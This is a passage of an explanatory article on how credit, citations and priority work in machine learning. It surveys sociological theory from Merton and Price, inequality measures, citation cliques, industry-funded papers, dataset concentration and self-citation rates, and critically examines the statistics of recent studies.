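# Citation, credit and priority disputes in machine learning

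## How is credit given in machine learning?

Credit in science is the recognition that researchers give one another for ideas, methods and results. In machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, it takes the form of citations in later papers, names for methods, prizes, jobs and money. Researchers argue a lot about priority, the claim to have published an idea first, and about whether a few well-connected groups get more recognition than their work deserves. Both are hard to judge without knowing how ideas become public, what a citation records, and why recognition was already very uneven in older sciences.

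### From preprint to prize

A machine learning idea usually appears first as a preprint, a paper posted online before or without peer review, mostly on the server arXiv. arXiv dates each posting, so preprints often serve as evidence in priority disputes. At about the same time, the authors submit the paper to a large annual conference such as NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. These conferences are as important in machine learning as journals are in most other fields. Several reviewers assess the paper under double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers are not told each other's names. Reviewers may still know who wrote it, because the conferences let authors post preprints under their own names and a reviewer who follows the field may have already read the paper. Most reviewers are also authors in the field, and many have a submission at the same conference. Authors often release their code as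 well, and sometimes the trained model, which may be the only part that other people use.

One idea can have separate dates for its preprint, conference paper and code, and perhaps an earlier one for a thesis or workshop talk. Which of two groups was first can therefore depend on which date is used.

A citation is the smallest unit of credit and the easiest to count. Naming a method brings more credit over time. Machine learning methods tend to be known by names their authors coined, such as Adam or Transformer, rather than by surnames, and people who use such a name usually cite the paper that introduced it, even if someone described a similar method earlier. Conferences give awards for best papers and for older papers that have had lasting influence, and the Association for Computing Machinery gives the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. Hiring committees and funders consider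 all of this, so recognition brings salaries, students and computing power, which make the next paper easier to write.

### What a citation records

Authors cite papers for many reasons, which a citation count does not distinguish. In *Trust-Aware Citation Cartel Ranking in Scholarly Knowledge Graphs*, Gupta, Udandarao and Bandi (2026) sorted about two million citations between computer science papers into six functions. A large language model labelled about 206,000 of them, and a smaller model trained on those labels labelled most of the rest. The researchers also weighted each function by their own judgement of how much real influence it reflects.

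| Function | What the citing authors do with the earlier paper | Share of citations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Use its method, tool or data | 36.7% | 1.0 |
| Result or comparison | Compare their results with it | 4.0% | 0.7 |
| Support | Take it as evidence for a claim | 1.0% | 0.5 |
| Contrast or criticism | Dispute or correct it | 0.2% | 0.3 |
| Background | Mention it as context | 57.2% | 0.2 |
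| Perfunctory | Mention it in passing | 1.0% | 0.1 |

Under these weights, ten passing mentions count as much as one use of a method, whereas an ordinary citation count gives them ten times as much. The shares are rough because Gupta and colleagues deliberately over-sampled parts of the network that looked unusual, and their models used titles and abstracts but not the sentence containing the citation. On a held-out test, the small model agreed with the large one 77.5% of the time, which is a weaker check than agreement with the citing authors would be.

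The table has no row for citations that an author added to please a reviewer. Such a citation would look like background or a passing mention, and only the author knows the reason for it. Authors can also learn an idea from a talk, a blog post or somebody's code and cite nothing for it. A citation count is therefore a fair record of how often people mentioned a paper, but it only imperfectly reflects how much they owed to it.

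### Being first, and being heard

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic account of why scientists fight over priority. In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), he argued that science as an institution values originality above almost everything and rewards it with recognition from peers. Anyone may use a published result, so recognition is nearly all that its author keeps. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton argued that the resulting pressure leads scientists to keep early work secret, quarrel bitterly over who came first, and publish prematurely to stake a claim.

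Scientists also value humility, so many deny caring about priority. Merton's rule of thumb was that when a biographer writes that a scientist took no interest in priority, a priority fight will probably turn up a few pages later. One of his cases was the surgeon W. S. Halsted, whom a colleague described as "indifferent to matters of priority". About twenty pages later in the same book, Halsted writes in a letter that he had anticipated all of another doctor's work by five or six years.

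Merton's 1961 paper *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* argued that discoveries are normally multiple, meaning that two or more people reach the same idea independently. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post on Merton's thought, quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". In his view, somebody will solve a problem once the necessary knowledge has accumulated and enough people are looking at it. Henry Cavendish, for example, left many discoveries unknown at his death, and other scientists made them again. Merton still thought genius mattered, because a genius does alone what would otherwise take a considerable number of lesser scientists.

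If Merton was right that all scientific discoveries are in principle made by more than one person, then two laboratories publishing nearly the same idea is poor evidence that one copied the other. The words "in principle" make his hypothesis hard to refute, because somebody else might later have made any discovery that has only one known discoverer. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes Merton calling the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible", then proposes to look at individual theorems and the clever people who found them.

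A much larger test came from Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*. Merton had 264 cases; they searched an archive of more than 40 million journal articles. For each article they counted the later papers that cite it alone (*i*), those that cite it together with its references (*j*), and those that cite only its references (*k*), and computed

D = (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*).

A high D means that later authors cite the new paper in place of the older work it drew on, as happened when Alan Turing's 1937 paper displaced Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper. If several influential papers with high scores share the same most-cited reference, Li and colleagues treat them as multiple discoveries, or siblings. Alonzo Church's 1936 paper, which recast the same results of Gödel's in a different formalism, is a sibling of Turing's. Li and colleagues found that breakthroughs come in multiples and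 that the number of siblings has a long tail. Some older papers gave rise to far more siblings than Merton's statistical model, which assumed independent chance events, would predict.

This evidence supports Merton less strongly than the size of the archive suggests. Two papers can displace the same predecessor without containing the same idea, and citation data cannot show that one team did not know of the other's work. Li and colleagues also excluded conference papers because citation practices differ there, but most machine learning research appears at conferences.

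Merton observed that a finding may go unnoticed until somebody makes it again and the field takes it up. His best-known paper on science, *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), is about who then receives the credit. It drew on interviews with Nobel laureates by the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman. The laureates repeatedly told her that famous scientists get too much credit, and unknown ones too little, for comparable contributions. Merton took the name from the Gospel of Matthew, in which those who have receive more, and those who do not have lose even what they have.

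He saw the effect in joint papers, where readers remember the name they already know. He also saw it when a famous and an unknown scientist make the same discovery independently, and the famous one ordinarily gets the main recognition. One laureate recalled a man, now "a footnote", who had an idea first but found nobody willing to try the experiment. Others did it later and won the Nobel Prize.

Merton thought this testimony credible because it came from the people who had benefited. But interviews cannot establish that the neglected work was as good as the celebrated work. That would require comparing similar papers by authors of different standing. Merton also saw that the effect can be useful, because a familiar name helps readers choose what to read. According to a study he cited, an individual chemist read about half of one per cent of the articles in chemistry journals.

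Merton's remarks on prizes bear on later arguments about who founded deep learning. The French Academy has only forty seats, so it left out some writers as talented as its members, including Descartes, Molière and Proust. Merton called this the "41st chair". Any prize with few winners will leave out people who did as much as the winners, even if the judges make no mistakes. The winners then find it easier to get resources for further research.

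### How citations breed citations

In 1976, Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, mathematically modeled the first half of the Gospel verse, that those who have will be given more. In *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes*, he assumed that a paper's chance of receiving the next citation is proportional to the number of citations it already has, plus one. The extra one stands for the publication itself; without it, an uncited paper could never be cited. Under this rule, a paper with nine citations is ten times as likely to receive the next one as a paper with none.

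Price showed the consequences with a simple game. Each paper has an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. Drawing the red ball counts as a success, and it goes back with another red ball before the next draw. Drawing the black ball ends the paper's run. After *n* successes the urn holds *n* + 1 red balls and one black, so the chance of another success is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The chance of at least *n* successes is the product 1/2 × 2/3 × ... × *n*/(*n* + 1), which equals 1/(*n* + 1). Of 1,000 papers, then, about 500 have no successes, ten have at least 99, and one has at least 999.

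All the urns started out the same, so extreme inequality can arise with no difference in merit between papers and no favouritism among authors. A skewed distribution of citations is therefore not enough to show that a clique exists or that merit is irrelevant. If better papers attract citations at a steadily higher rate, past citations will also predict future ones, and the final distribution may look much the same.

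Price departed from Merton on one point. In Price's model, a paper that nobody cites this month is no less likely to find a reader next month, because the model does not count a missing citation as an event.

Lerman, Hodas and Wu (2017), in *Bounded Rationality in Scholarly Knowledge Discovery*, attribute people's preference for citing what others have cited to limited attention. In about 450,000 physics papers, and in American patents and federal court opinions, they found that people favour work that is easy to find, recent or already popular. Citation by a popular paper made a work easier to find but did not otherwise add to its prestige. The evidence is observational, but it offers an ordinary explanation for Price's rule that does not depend on authors citing their friends.

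Discoveries are also sometimes named after the wrong person. In 1980 the statistician Stephen Stigler stated his law of eponymy: "No scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer." *Decades of Jurimetrics* (2020) quotes his examples, including the Cauchy distribution, which Poisson published 29 years before Cauchy wrote about it. Stigler named the law after himself as a joke, and LITFL's *Stigler's Law of Eponymy* notes that he credited Merton with the idea. Physicists and mathematicians have their own names for it. Jackson (2007), in *Examples of the Zeroth Theorem of the History of Science*, mentions Arnol'd's law and sensibly adds the word "often", since a collection of striking cases cannot show how common the error is.

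Price's model has a similar history. He acknowledged that Udny Yule and Herbert Simon had worked out the underlying mathematics before him. *Re-inventing Willis*, a survey of such repetitions, lists two rediscoveries of Simon's 1955 process, one in 1992 and another in 1999, when the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert used it to explain how networks grow.

### Three measures

Take five papers with 0, 1, 2, 7 and 90 citations.

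The h-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations each. Here it is 2, because two papers have at least two citations each but there are not three with at least three. If the top paper had 9,000 citations instead of 90, the h-index would still be 2. The index therefore depends on steady output and barely reflects a single great success.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when all papers have equally many citations to nearly 1 when one paper out of many has them all. It is the average difference in citations between two papers, over every ordered pair and including each paper paired with itself, divided by twice the mean. For the five papers here, the differences add up to 744 over 25 pairs, an average of 29.76. The mean is 20 citations, so the coefficient is 29.76/40, or about 0.74. With five papers it cannot exceed 0.8.

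For groups, the useful measure is the observed-to-expected ratio, which is the number of citations a group receives divided by the number it would receive under a stated baseline. If a group writes 50 of a field's 1,000 papers, and those 1,000 papers receive 20,000 citations, then a baseline proportional to the number of papers gives the group 5% of the citations, or 1,000. If it actually receives 3,000, the ratio is 3. But if the group works on a popular topic, where papers by anyone receive two and a half times the average, the expected number rises to 2,500 and the ratio falls to 1.2. Much of the disagreement about favouritism in citation is about which baseline is fair.

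### Why groups cite themselves

In the early 1960s, Price noticed that scientists in fast-growing fields gather in informal groups of up to about a hundred people, who exchange drafts and meet at the same research centres and summer schools. He called these groups invisible colleges. He wrote that in such a group "everybody who is anybody has worked with everybody else" (quoted in Harvey, 2012, *Social Research Glossary*).

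The sociologist Diana Crane studied whether scientists in a research area form social groups or "simply read each other's work" with no personal contact, as she recalled in *How Scientists Communicate* (1989). Citations alone cannot answer that question, so she also sent out questionnaires. According to Harvey, she sampled 102 authors in mathematics and 221 in rural sociology. She found small groups of collaborators, linked to one another through a few very productive people. Crane reported in 1969 that a tie to one of those people was enough to bring a less productive scientist into a large network of influence. Her respondents named scientists from outside the area as often as scientists within it, so the network was not closed.

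Crane distinguished such a college from a "school", whose members accept a leader's ideas uncritically and may start their own journal to avoid outside referees. She later described her model as highly speculative and her early data as very limited, though she thought most later studies had supported the model.

An invisible college need not do anything improper, so separate terms are useful for groups that might. A citation clique is a set of researchers who cite one another more than the relevance of their work explains, whether or not they intend to. A citation cartel is a clique whose members deliberately trade citations to raise their counts. In a collusion ring, reviewers and authors secretly arrange to review and favour one another's submissions. Its members aim to get papers accepted by a conference, and their arrangement may leave no trace in reference lists.

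These groups are hard to tell from an honest specialty using citation data alone. Gupta and colleagues used a program to divide their citation network into communities, then ranked them by how suspicious they looked. The top community had 1,079 papers with 8,603 citations among them, about 254 times the expected number. The ratio is high partly because the program builds communities from papers that cite one another more than expected. Small communities can also reach far higher ratios than large ones. A group that makes and receives 1% of all citations would be expected to keep 1% of its citations inside the group, so its ratio is 100 if it cites only itself, while the ratio for a group with 10% of all citations can't exceed 10.

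Gupta and colleagues therefore also classified the internal citations and found that 64% were superficial, meaning background or passing mentions. The figure for all the citations they classified was 58% (see the table above), so the community hardly stands out on this measure. They say that dense citation is not suspicious in itself, and they offer the ranking as a list for people to inspect, with no finding of misconduct.

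Shared topics, personal acquaintance and deliberate coordination can each produce a cluster of researchers who cite one another heavily, and telling these causes apart takes evidence from outside the citation graph. Suppose twenty researchers work on one kind of image generator and receive three times as many citations as their number of papers predicts. If strangers who work on the same problem cite the twenty as often as the twenty cite one another, the topic explains the cluster.

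If an excess remains, personal acquaintance may explain it. People know what their friends have written, often before it is public, and may overlook an equally relevant paper by somebody they have never met. One way to test this is to check whether researchers who move to a new laboratory but keep the same topic start citing their new colleagues. The test is imperfect because people often move in order to work on something new.

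The best evidence of coordinated citation is direct, such as messages in which people agree to cite one another, or a review that demands references to the reviewer's own papers. Weaker signs include citations unrelated to the sentences they are attached to, citations returned within weeks, and references that are missing from the preprint but appear in the published version. Friends who read each other's drafts will produce some of the same signs, so the signs justify asking the authors questions but don't prove coordination.

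## How concentrated are citations, and who receives them?

Citations are very unequal in AI, as they are in the rest of science, so calling AI unusually closed requires a comparison with other fields. Nielsen and Andersen (2021) analysed 26 million research articles. Their main finding, as reported in Times Higher Education's *Elite scientists increase stranglehold on academic publishing* (2021), was that the most-cited 1% of authors in the natural, health and agricultural sciences received 21% of citations in 2015, up from 14% in 2000. Part of the rise may come from the way research is organised. Author lists grew longer over those years, and a senior scientist named on a large team's papers collects citations from all of them.

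### Papers

*Universality of Citation Distributions for Academic Institutions and Journals* (Chatterjee, Ghosh and Chakrabarti, 2016) examined citations to individual papers from many institutions. It found a Gini coefficient of around 0.66 among papers from one institution in a single year, and about 0.58 among papers in one journal. Institutions differed a lot in their average number of citations, but dividing each paper's citations by its institution's average gave distributions of much the same shape. A Gini coefficient of about 0.6 is therefore ordinary, and a similar figure in AI would not point to anything peculiar to the field.

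Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, calculated a yearly figure for computer science from 7.2 million papers. It was about 0.60 until 2017, rose to a peak of 0.69, and has since fallen slightly. They show no figures from before 2012 because the citation records are incomplete.

Their calculation leaves out papers that nobody cited in the year in question, which makes citations look more equal than they are. If a share *u* of papers receives nothing and the Gini coefficient among the rest is *G*, the coefficient for all papers is

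*u* + (1 − *u*)*G*.

If *G* is 0.69 among cited papers and half of all papers are uncited, *G* for all papers would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.69, or about 0.85. Two studies that treat uncited papers differently can therefore report very different numbers for the same field, and the 0.69 for computer science can't be ranked against the 0.66 for institutions.

The rise since 2017 is more informative, because the method stays the same from year to year. Lu and colleagues link it to the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, which appeared that year. They also found that topics narrowed, with the Gini coefficient for keywords in abstracts rising from 0.26 to 0.33 within eight years. When more researchers work on fewer topics, more of them will cite the same papers, whoever wrote them. AI also grew from 40% of computer science papers in 2017 to over 55% in 2025. Growth in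 one branch with its own citation habits can change the figure for the whole field even if citation patterns within each branch stay the same, so 0.69 is only a rough guide to citation concentration within AI.

Citations are distributed more unequally among preprints than among journal articles. Miura and Sakata (2025), in *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite*, matched each category of preprints with the ten journals most similar to it in field, age and average citations. Over five years, citations in every broad subject were more unequal among preprints than in the matched journals, and the Gini coefficient for all preprints together was 0.88. In computer science, citations were still more concentrated among preprints when outliers such as "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the Transformer, were excluded.

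Miura and Sakata tested whether Price's rule, under which citations attract citations, could explain the inequality they saw in citations. They let a paper's chance of the next citation depend on its current count raised to a power α. That inequality would require an α of about 1.3, but they measured a value below 1. They then grouped authors by how often others cited their journal articles. The gap between top and average authors was wider for preprints than for journal articles, and Miura and Sakata concluded that readers rely more on a known name when no journal has vetted the work.

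That is plausible, but journal selection alone could widen the gap for preprints, even if nobody looked at the names. Journals reject weak papers, so an average author's journal articles have passed a filter that the same author's preprints have not. The preprint categories are also far larger than the journals. The computer science categories averaged about 117,000 papers, compared with about 1,350 in a matched journal, and Miura and Sakata accept that readers can't give so many papers equal attention. They also left out the effect of conferences, which is a serious gap for machine learning.

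### Authors and institutions

Citations can be as unevenly distributed across one person's papers as across a whole field's. In *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026) used Google Scholar citations for 25 scientists, mostly physicists and including themselves. Yann LeCun, a leading machine learning researcher in the sample, has about 495,000 citations to 658 papers and a Gini coefficient of 0.913. The top 1% of his papers, which is six or seven of them, received 54% of his citations. The less-cited half received 0.9%, an average of roughly 14 citations each. The 15 Nobel laureates in the sample have an average Gini coefficient of 0.81, with 30% of citations going to the top 1% of papers.

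LeCun's citations would be spread much more evenly if his admirers cited whatever he wrote, so a famous name is evidently not enough to make a paper widely cited. His name may still help a little, since a similar minor paper by an unknown author might have received fewer than 14 citations.

Frahm and Shepelyansky also studied citations within eight universities, where about 65% went to 10% of the scientists. The universities cover many subjects, and papers in some subjects have far longer reference lists than papers in others, so this figure partly reflects differences between subjects.

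In *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) counted authors, institutions and citations for 692 papers on bias in AI systems. The median paper had 9 citations and the mean was 93.5. The three most-cited papers, less than 0.5% of the set, together had 14,541 citations, about 22% of the total.

Output was less unequal across institutions than citations were across papers. The Gini coefficient for output was 0.59 across 703 institutions when the researchers counted every author, and 0.39 across 369 institutions when they counted only first authors. Both figures exclude institutions with no papers. Most institutions in the first-author count can have had only one or two papers, which keeps the second figure low.

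In general work on fairness, the largest of the five topics, Google had the highest share of contributions among the leading institutions when all authors were counted (18.6%), but only 9.6% when just first authors were counted. Carnegie Mellon University's share was 11.1% for all authors and 15.8% for first authors. Counting every author's affiliation can therefore make a company look more dominant than counting only those who led the papers.

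### Countries

Of the same 692 papers, 48.7% had a first author from the United States, and the share was 58.3% in general fairness research. The Gini coefficient across the 52 contributing countries was 0.78. Countries have very different numbers of researchers, so this figure would be high even if every researcher wrote the same number of papers. Shrestha and colleagues searched mainly English-language databases and say they can't fully distinguish a lack of research from gaps in database coverage.

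Countries rank differently by citations than by share of papers. The median American paper had 13 citations, compared with 14 for Britain and 21 for Canada. China and India had the lowest medians of the ten most productive countries. Shrestha and colleagues found no significant relationship between a country's output and its median citations (a rank correlation of 0.073), but with only eleven countries, their test would detect only a strong relationship.

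Gomez, Herman and Parigi (2022) found that leading countries receive more citations than the content of their papers predicts, and that the excess has grown over time. Their study, *Leading countries in global science increasingly receive more citations than other countries*, covered nearly 20 million papers from 150 fields. American papers, for example, might be cited more because Americans work on popular topics. The researchers tried to account for this by measuring how similar the abstracts from two countries were, and using the similarity to predict how often each country should cite the other. Gomez told Physics World that much of the excess comes from scientists in the core countries over-recognising one another.

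This is better evidence than a raw share because it removes much of the effect of topic. It does not remove the effect of quality, since the abstracts of a careful experiment and a sloppy one can use the same words. Membership of the core also changes. According to Physics World, other countries under-cited China in the 1980s and 1990s, but by the 2000s it was receiving more citations than expected, particularly in physics, mathematics, engineering and computational sciences.

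In *Convergence and Inequality in Research Globalization*, Mishra and Wang (2021) found a similar split in about 56 million papers. Upper-middle-income countries were catching up with rich ones, and China was doing so in AI, while lower-middle-income and low-income countries fell further behind. Their data assign a company's papers to the country of its headquarters, so the work of Microsoft's laboratories in Asia, India and Cambridge counts as American. This inflates the American share of AI research, because companies do much of it.

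### Papers with industry funding

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch et al., 2025) measures companies' influence by funding rather than by authors' affiliations, a common measure. The researchers took 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences between 1998 and 2022 and used Scopus, a large database of research papers, to find the funders thanked in the acknowledgements. Their version of Scopus had no match for NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, so they replaced it with ICML. The sample therefore lacks some of the most-cited papers in the field, including the Transformer paper and the one on AlexNet, the image recognition model that set off the deep learning boom in 2012.

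Industry funded 0.6% of the papers in 1998, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. A paper counts as industry-funded if its acknowledgements name a funder that is neither public nor non-profit, which includes smaller companies as well as Google and Microsoft. Papers with no named funder count as unfunded, though some may be by company employees, who have no grant to acknowledge.

| Funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h-index | h-index divided by papers |
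|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 304.07 | 570 | 11.9% |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 170.68 | 893 | 3.5% |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 48.86 | 380 | 1.9% |

The medians are the most convincing result because a few famous papers can't shift them much. But Gnewuch and Ruas did not match papers by year or topic, and although they label these figures as covering five years, the counts add up to the whole sample since 1998. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, but they appeared when the field had far fewer people to cite them. Industry funding was rare before 2016, so the three groups differ in age, and the medians mix the effects of age and funding.

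Gnewuch and Ruas also state that 12% of industry-funded papers have a high citation impact, against 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded ones. These percentages, rounded from the last column of the table, are misleading. Each is a group's h-index divided by its number of papers, which can give a larger group a lower score even when its papers are cited equally often. For example, ten papers with ten citations each have an h-index of 10, which is 100% of the papers, while a hundred such papers also have an h-index of 10, which is 10% of them.

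Price's urn game, in which every paper starts out equal, can be used to estimate the effect of group size. About *N*/(*n* + 1) of *N* papers reach at least *n* successes, so the h-index is close to the square root of *N*. A group of 4,801 papers would have an h-index of about 68, or 1.4% of its papers, and a group of 25,190 would have one of about 158, or 0.6%. Group size alone would then make the smaller group's percentage more than twice as high. The actual percentages, 11.9% and 3.5%, differ by a factor of 3.4, so under this model most of the apparent advantage comes from group size. The unfunded group is nearly as large as the publicly funded one, so size affects the comparison between those two much less.

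Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and wrongly conclude that funding explains 13.3% of the variance. The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, which is 1.8%. They also attribute the correlation to Levene's test, which compares how widely groups are spread and does not produce a correlation. The 1.8% figure is compatible with the large gap between the medians because citations vary so much within each group that knowing a paper's funder does little to predict its citation count.

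#### The Citation Preference Ratio

Gnewuch and Ruas propose the Citation Preference Ratio, which divides observed citations by the number expected from a group's share of the papers. It can be calculated from the table. Multiplying each group's number of papers by its mean citations and adding the results gives a total of about 6.73 million citations. Industry funded 9.6% of the papers, so those papers would be expected to receive about 648,000 citations. They received about 1.46 million, for a ratio of 2.25. The ratio is 1.26 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 0.36 for unfunded papers.

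Gnewuch and Ruas also report yearly ratios that count only citations from AI papers. Industry-funded papers did not exceed a ratio of 1 until 2021, and unfunded papers had a higher ratio than industry-funded ones until 2022. If unfunded papers averaged 49 citations and industry-funded ones 304, it is hard to see how AI researchers could have favoured unfunded papers for most of that period. The yearly ratios may cover a different set of cited papers, but Gnewuch and Ruas don't explain the conflict. They also report collecting about 2.3 million citations to their AI papers, roughly a third of what those averages imply. The upward trend for industry-funded work may well be real, but I would not rely much on the exact ratios.

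#### Insularity and citation age

The study's full title also claims "Greater Insularity" for industry-funded papers. Gnewuch and Ruas measured this by taking the share of industry-funded papers' citations that go to other industry-funded papers, then subtracting the average share of citations that all three groups give to industry-funded papers. The difference was about 2 percentage points. This understates the gap between industry-funded papers and the other two groups, because the average includes the industry-funded group. For example, if industry-funded papers gave 15% of their citations to industry-funded work and the other two groups gave 12% each, the average would be 13% and the difference 2 points, but the gap from the other two groups would be 3 points.

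The other two groups favoured their own kind by more than 2 percentage points, which contradicts the paper's title. But this does not establish that industry-funded research is the least insular, because percentage points understate the preferences of small groups. A rise from 13% to 15% is proportionally larger than a rise from 50% to 54%.

Between 2018 and 2022, the share of references to industry-funded work grew by 41% in industry-funded papers, 44% in papers with other funding and 39% in unfunded papers. Gnewuch and Ruas describe industry-funded research as increasingly insular, but the similar growth in all three groups suggests that industry-funded work was becoming more popular generally.

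Industry-funded papers do cite newer work on average, but the largest gap, with unfunded papers, is only about three months. A 2022 paper that cites one paper from 2010 and one from 2020 has a mean citation age of 7 years. For papers from 2018 to 2022, the average was 4.79 years with industry funding, 4.92 with other funding and 5.08 with none (5.03 in the study's text).

### Why industry-funded papers receive more citations

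Favouritism is only one possible explanation for the higher medians. Differences between broad subfields probably explain little, because industry funded 10% of papers overall between 2018 and 2022 and no more than 11% in any of the five subfields. Narrower topics could matter more, since companies may fund topics that are about to become popular.

Companies may also pick better researchers, though the data don't measure quality. Papers with public or non-profit funding have a median citation count 4.4 times that of unfunded papers, and industry-funded papers have about twice the median of papers with public or non-profit funding. The larger gap therefore doesn't involve companies. Public agencies also choose whom to fund, so selection by funders could explain much of both gaps.

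Computing power may be another reason. A company can give researchers access to machines and models that a university can't afford, and larger experiments may yield results that more people need to cite. Gnewuch and Ruas had no figures for computing power or grant size, so they couldn't separate the effect of computing power from that of quality.

They point to widely used tools such as PyTorch, a programming library from Meta that many researchers use to build neural networks. Those researchers often cite the PyTorch paper, but it appeared at NeurIPS, so it is not among the 49,811. A few such tools would also raise the mean far more than the median. Tools can explain the gap in medians only if the typical industry-funded paper comes with code, data or a model that others use. They did not check whether it does.

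A funder's fame could also affect citations. If readers trust a paper more because Google paid for it, the same paper would receive fewer citations without Google's name. But few readers look at the acknowledgements, where funders are named, so any effect of reputation more likely comes from the authors and their affiliations. Gnewuch and Ruas did not compare similar papers by authors of different standing.

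### Benchmark datasets

The case for useful tools is easier to examine with benchmark datasets, which are shared collections of examples that researchers use to compare their models. A paper that uses a dataset normally cites the paper that introduced it, so a popular dataset brings its makers credit for years.

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) measured how concentrated dataset use is, using records from Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to the datasets they used. They assigned each dataset to the institution of the last author on the paper that introduced it. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 uses, and the Gini coefficient across institutions had risen above 0.80. Within a single task, such as recognising faces, the median Gini coefficient across datasets was 0.60 in 2020. After allowing for the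 size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that this coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015, with a weaker trend in language research.

New datasets were plentiful. In more than half of the tasks, at least 62.5% of the datasets in use were made specifically for that task, yet at least 57.8% of the papers used datasets borrowed from other tasks. In image generation, only 7.49% of papers tested models on datasets made for that task.

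Koch and colleagues give practical reasons for some of this concentration. Researchers need a common test to compare results, and large datasets are expensive to make or require data that few institutions hold, such as medical records. Koch and colleagues also suspect a Matthew effect, in which results on a well-known dataset look more credible even when a less famous one would suit the problem better. A researcher who picks the famous dataset to satisfy reviewers adds to its makers' citations, even if he or she doesn't know them or owe them a favour.

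Part of the concentration comes from differences in the datasets' ages. In the same website's records, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found that the top 10% of language datasets and the top 5% of vision datasets were used in as many papers as all the others combined. Among datasets of similar age, those with first results in 2018, the figures were 22% and 21%.

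More recent figures cover datasets rather than the institutions behind them. In 2024, 83% of datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and data, had fewer than a hundred downloads, according to *We Need Improved Data Curation and Attribution in AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025). *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) found that papers on recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users, use about 2.9 datasets each and that a few familiar ones still dominate.

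## Do researchers mostly cite themselves and their own circle?

A few papers receive a large share of the citations in AI. Those citations could come from across the field or from small groups whose members keep citing one another, and we can only tell which by looking at who cites whom. Self-citation, in which the citing and cited papers share at least one author, is the easiest case to measure.

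### Two self-citation rates

People quote two self-citation rates, often without saying which one they mean. One is the share of a paper's references that go to its authors' earlier work. The other is the share of citations to the paper that come from its authors' later work. If four of a paper's 40 references are to its authors' earlier work, the first rate is 10%. If 12 later papers cite it and its authors wrote five of those, the second rate is 42%.

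Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière (2023), in *Are self-citations a normal feature of knowledge accumulation?*, used 63 million articles from all the sciences to compare how the two rates change over a career. Researchers' rate for references starts low, because they have little of their own work to cite, and rises throughout their careers. Their rate for incoming citations starts high, because hardly anybody else knows their work, and falls as other people discover it. The two curves cross between six and ten years after a first publication. A senior professor can therefore look like a heavy self-citer when measured by references and a light one when measured by incoming citations. Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière recommend using references to detect abuse, since authors control their reference lists but not how many strangers cite them.

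The self-citation rate also depends on whether one counts papers or people. Suppose four people write a paper that cites an earlier paper by three people, and one person is an author of both. Counted by paper, this is a self-citation, but three of the four citing authors have cited somebody else. Longer author lists therefore raise the rate for papers even if nobody's citation habits change.

### How common self-citation is

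There is very little data on self-citation in machine learning, and no rate for the field seems to be available. The closest good data come from computer systems, a neighbouring branch of computer science that covers operating systems, networks, databases and security. Frachtenberg (2023), in *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers*, followed 2,088 papers from 50 systems conferences held in 2017. After five years, the average paper had received 24.1% of its citations from its own authors, and 78.4% of papers had at least one self-citation. Self-citations made up more than half of all citations for 252 papers, about one in eight.

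Frachtenberg compares the 24.1% with earlier estimates of 24% for computer science papers from Norway, 15% for the physical sciences and 9% for all sciences. In a much larger study, *Men Set Their Own Cites High* (2017), King, Bergstrom and colleagues examined 8.2 million references between papers in JSTOR, a digital archive of scholarly work. They found that 9.4% were self-citations, close to the earlier estimate for all sciences.

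Systems researchers seem to cite themselves more than twice as much as other scholars, but part of the gap probably comes from how the studies calculated their averages. Frachtenberg averaged the rates of separate papers, so a paper with four citations counts as much as one with a thousand. King and colleagues divided all the self-citations by all the references. If one paper has two self-citations out of four citations and another has eight out of 196, their rates are 50% and 4%, which average 27%. Dividing the total self-citations by the total citations gives 10 out of 200, or 5%. Frachtenberg does not explain how the older studies calculated their rates, or whether they counted references or incoming citations.

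In the systems data, better-known papers have lower self-citation rates. The most-cited quarter of papers received about 10% of their citations from their own authors, and only 11 of the 252 papers cited mostly by their own authors were in that quarter.

Self-citations also tend to come early, since authors know about their own work before anyone else. Papers first cited within six months averaged 55.6% self-citations, compared with 42.0% for those first cited in the following six months. Many of a paper's citations in its first few months may therefore come from its own authors, which matters in a field as fast as machine learning, where people may be tempted to judge papers that early.

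Machine learning may resemble systems research, because both fields publish mainly at conferences and research teams often build on their own earlier work. But machine learning is much larger, so more strangers could cite any given paper. Even a reliable average would hide differences between topics. Lerner, Wittek and Heiberger (2026), in *Do Network Mechanisms in Science Vary Across Research Topics?*, studied about 590,000 cancer research papers on 32 topics and found that self-citation was stronger in older topics. If the same is true of machine learning, researchers on a three-year-old topic will cite themselves less than those on a thirty-year-old one, simply because the topic is newer.

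### Men and women

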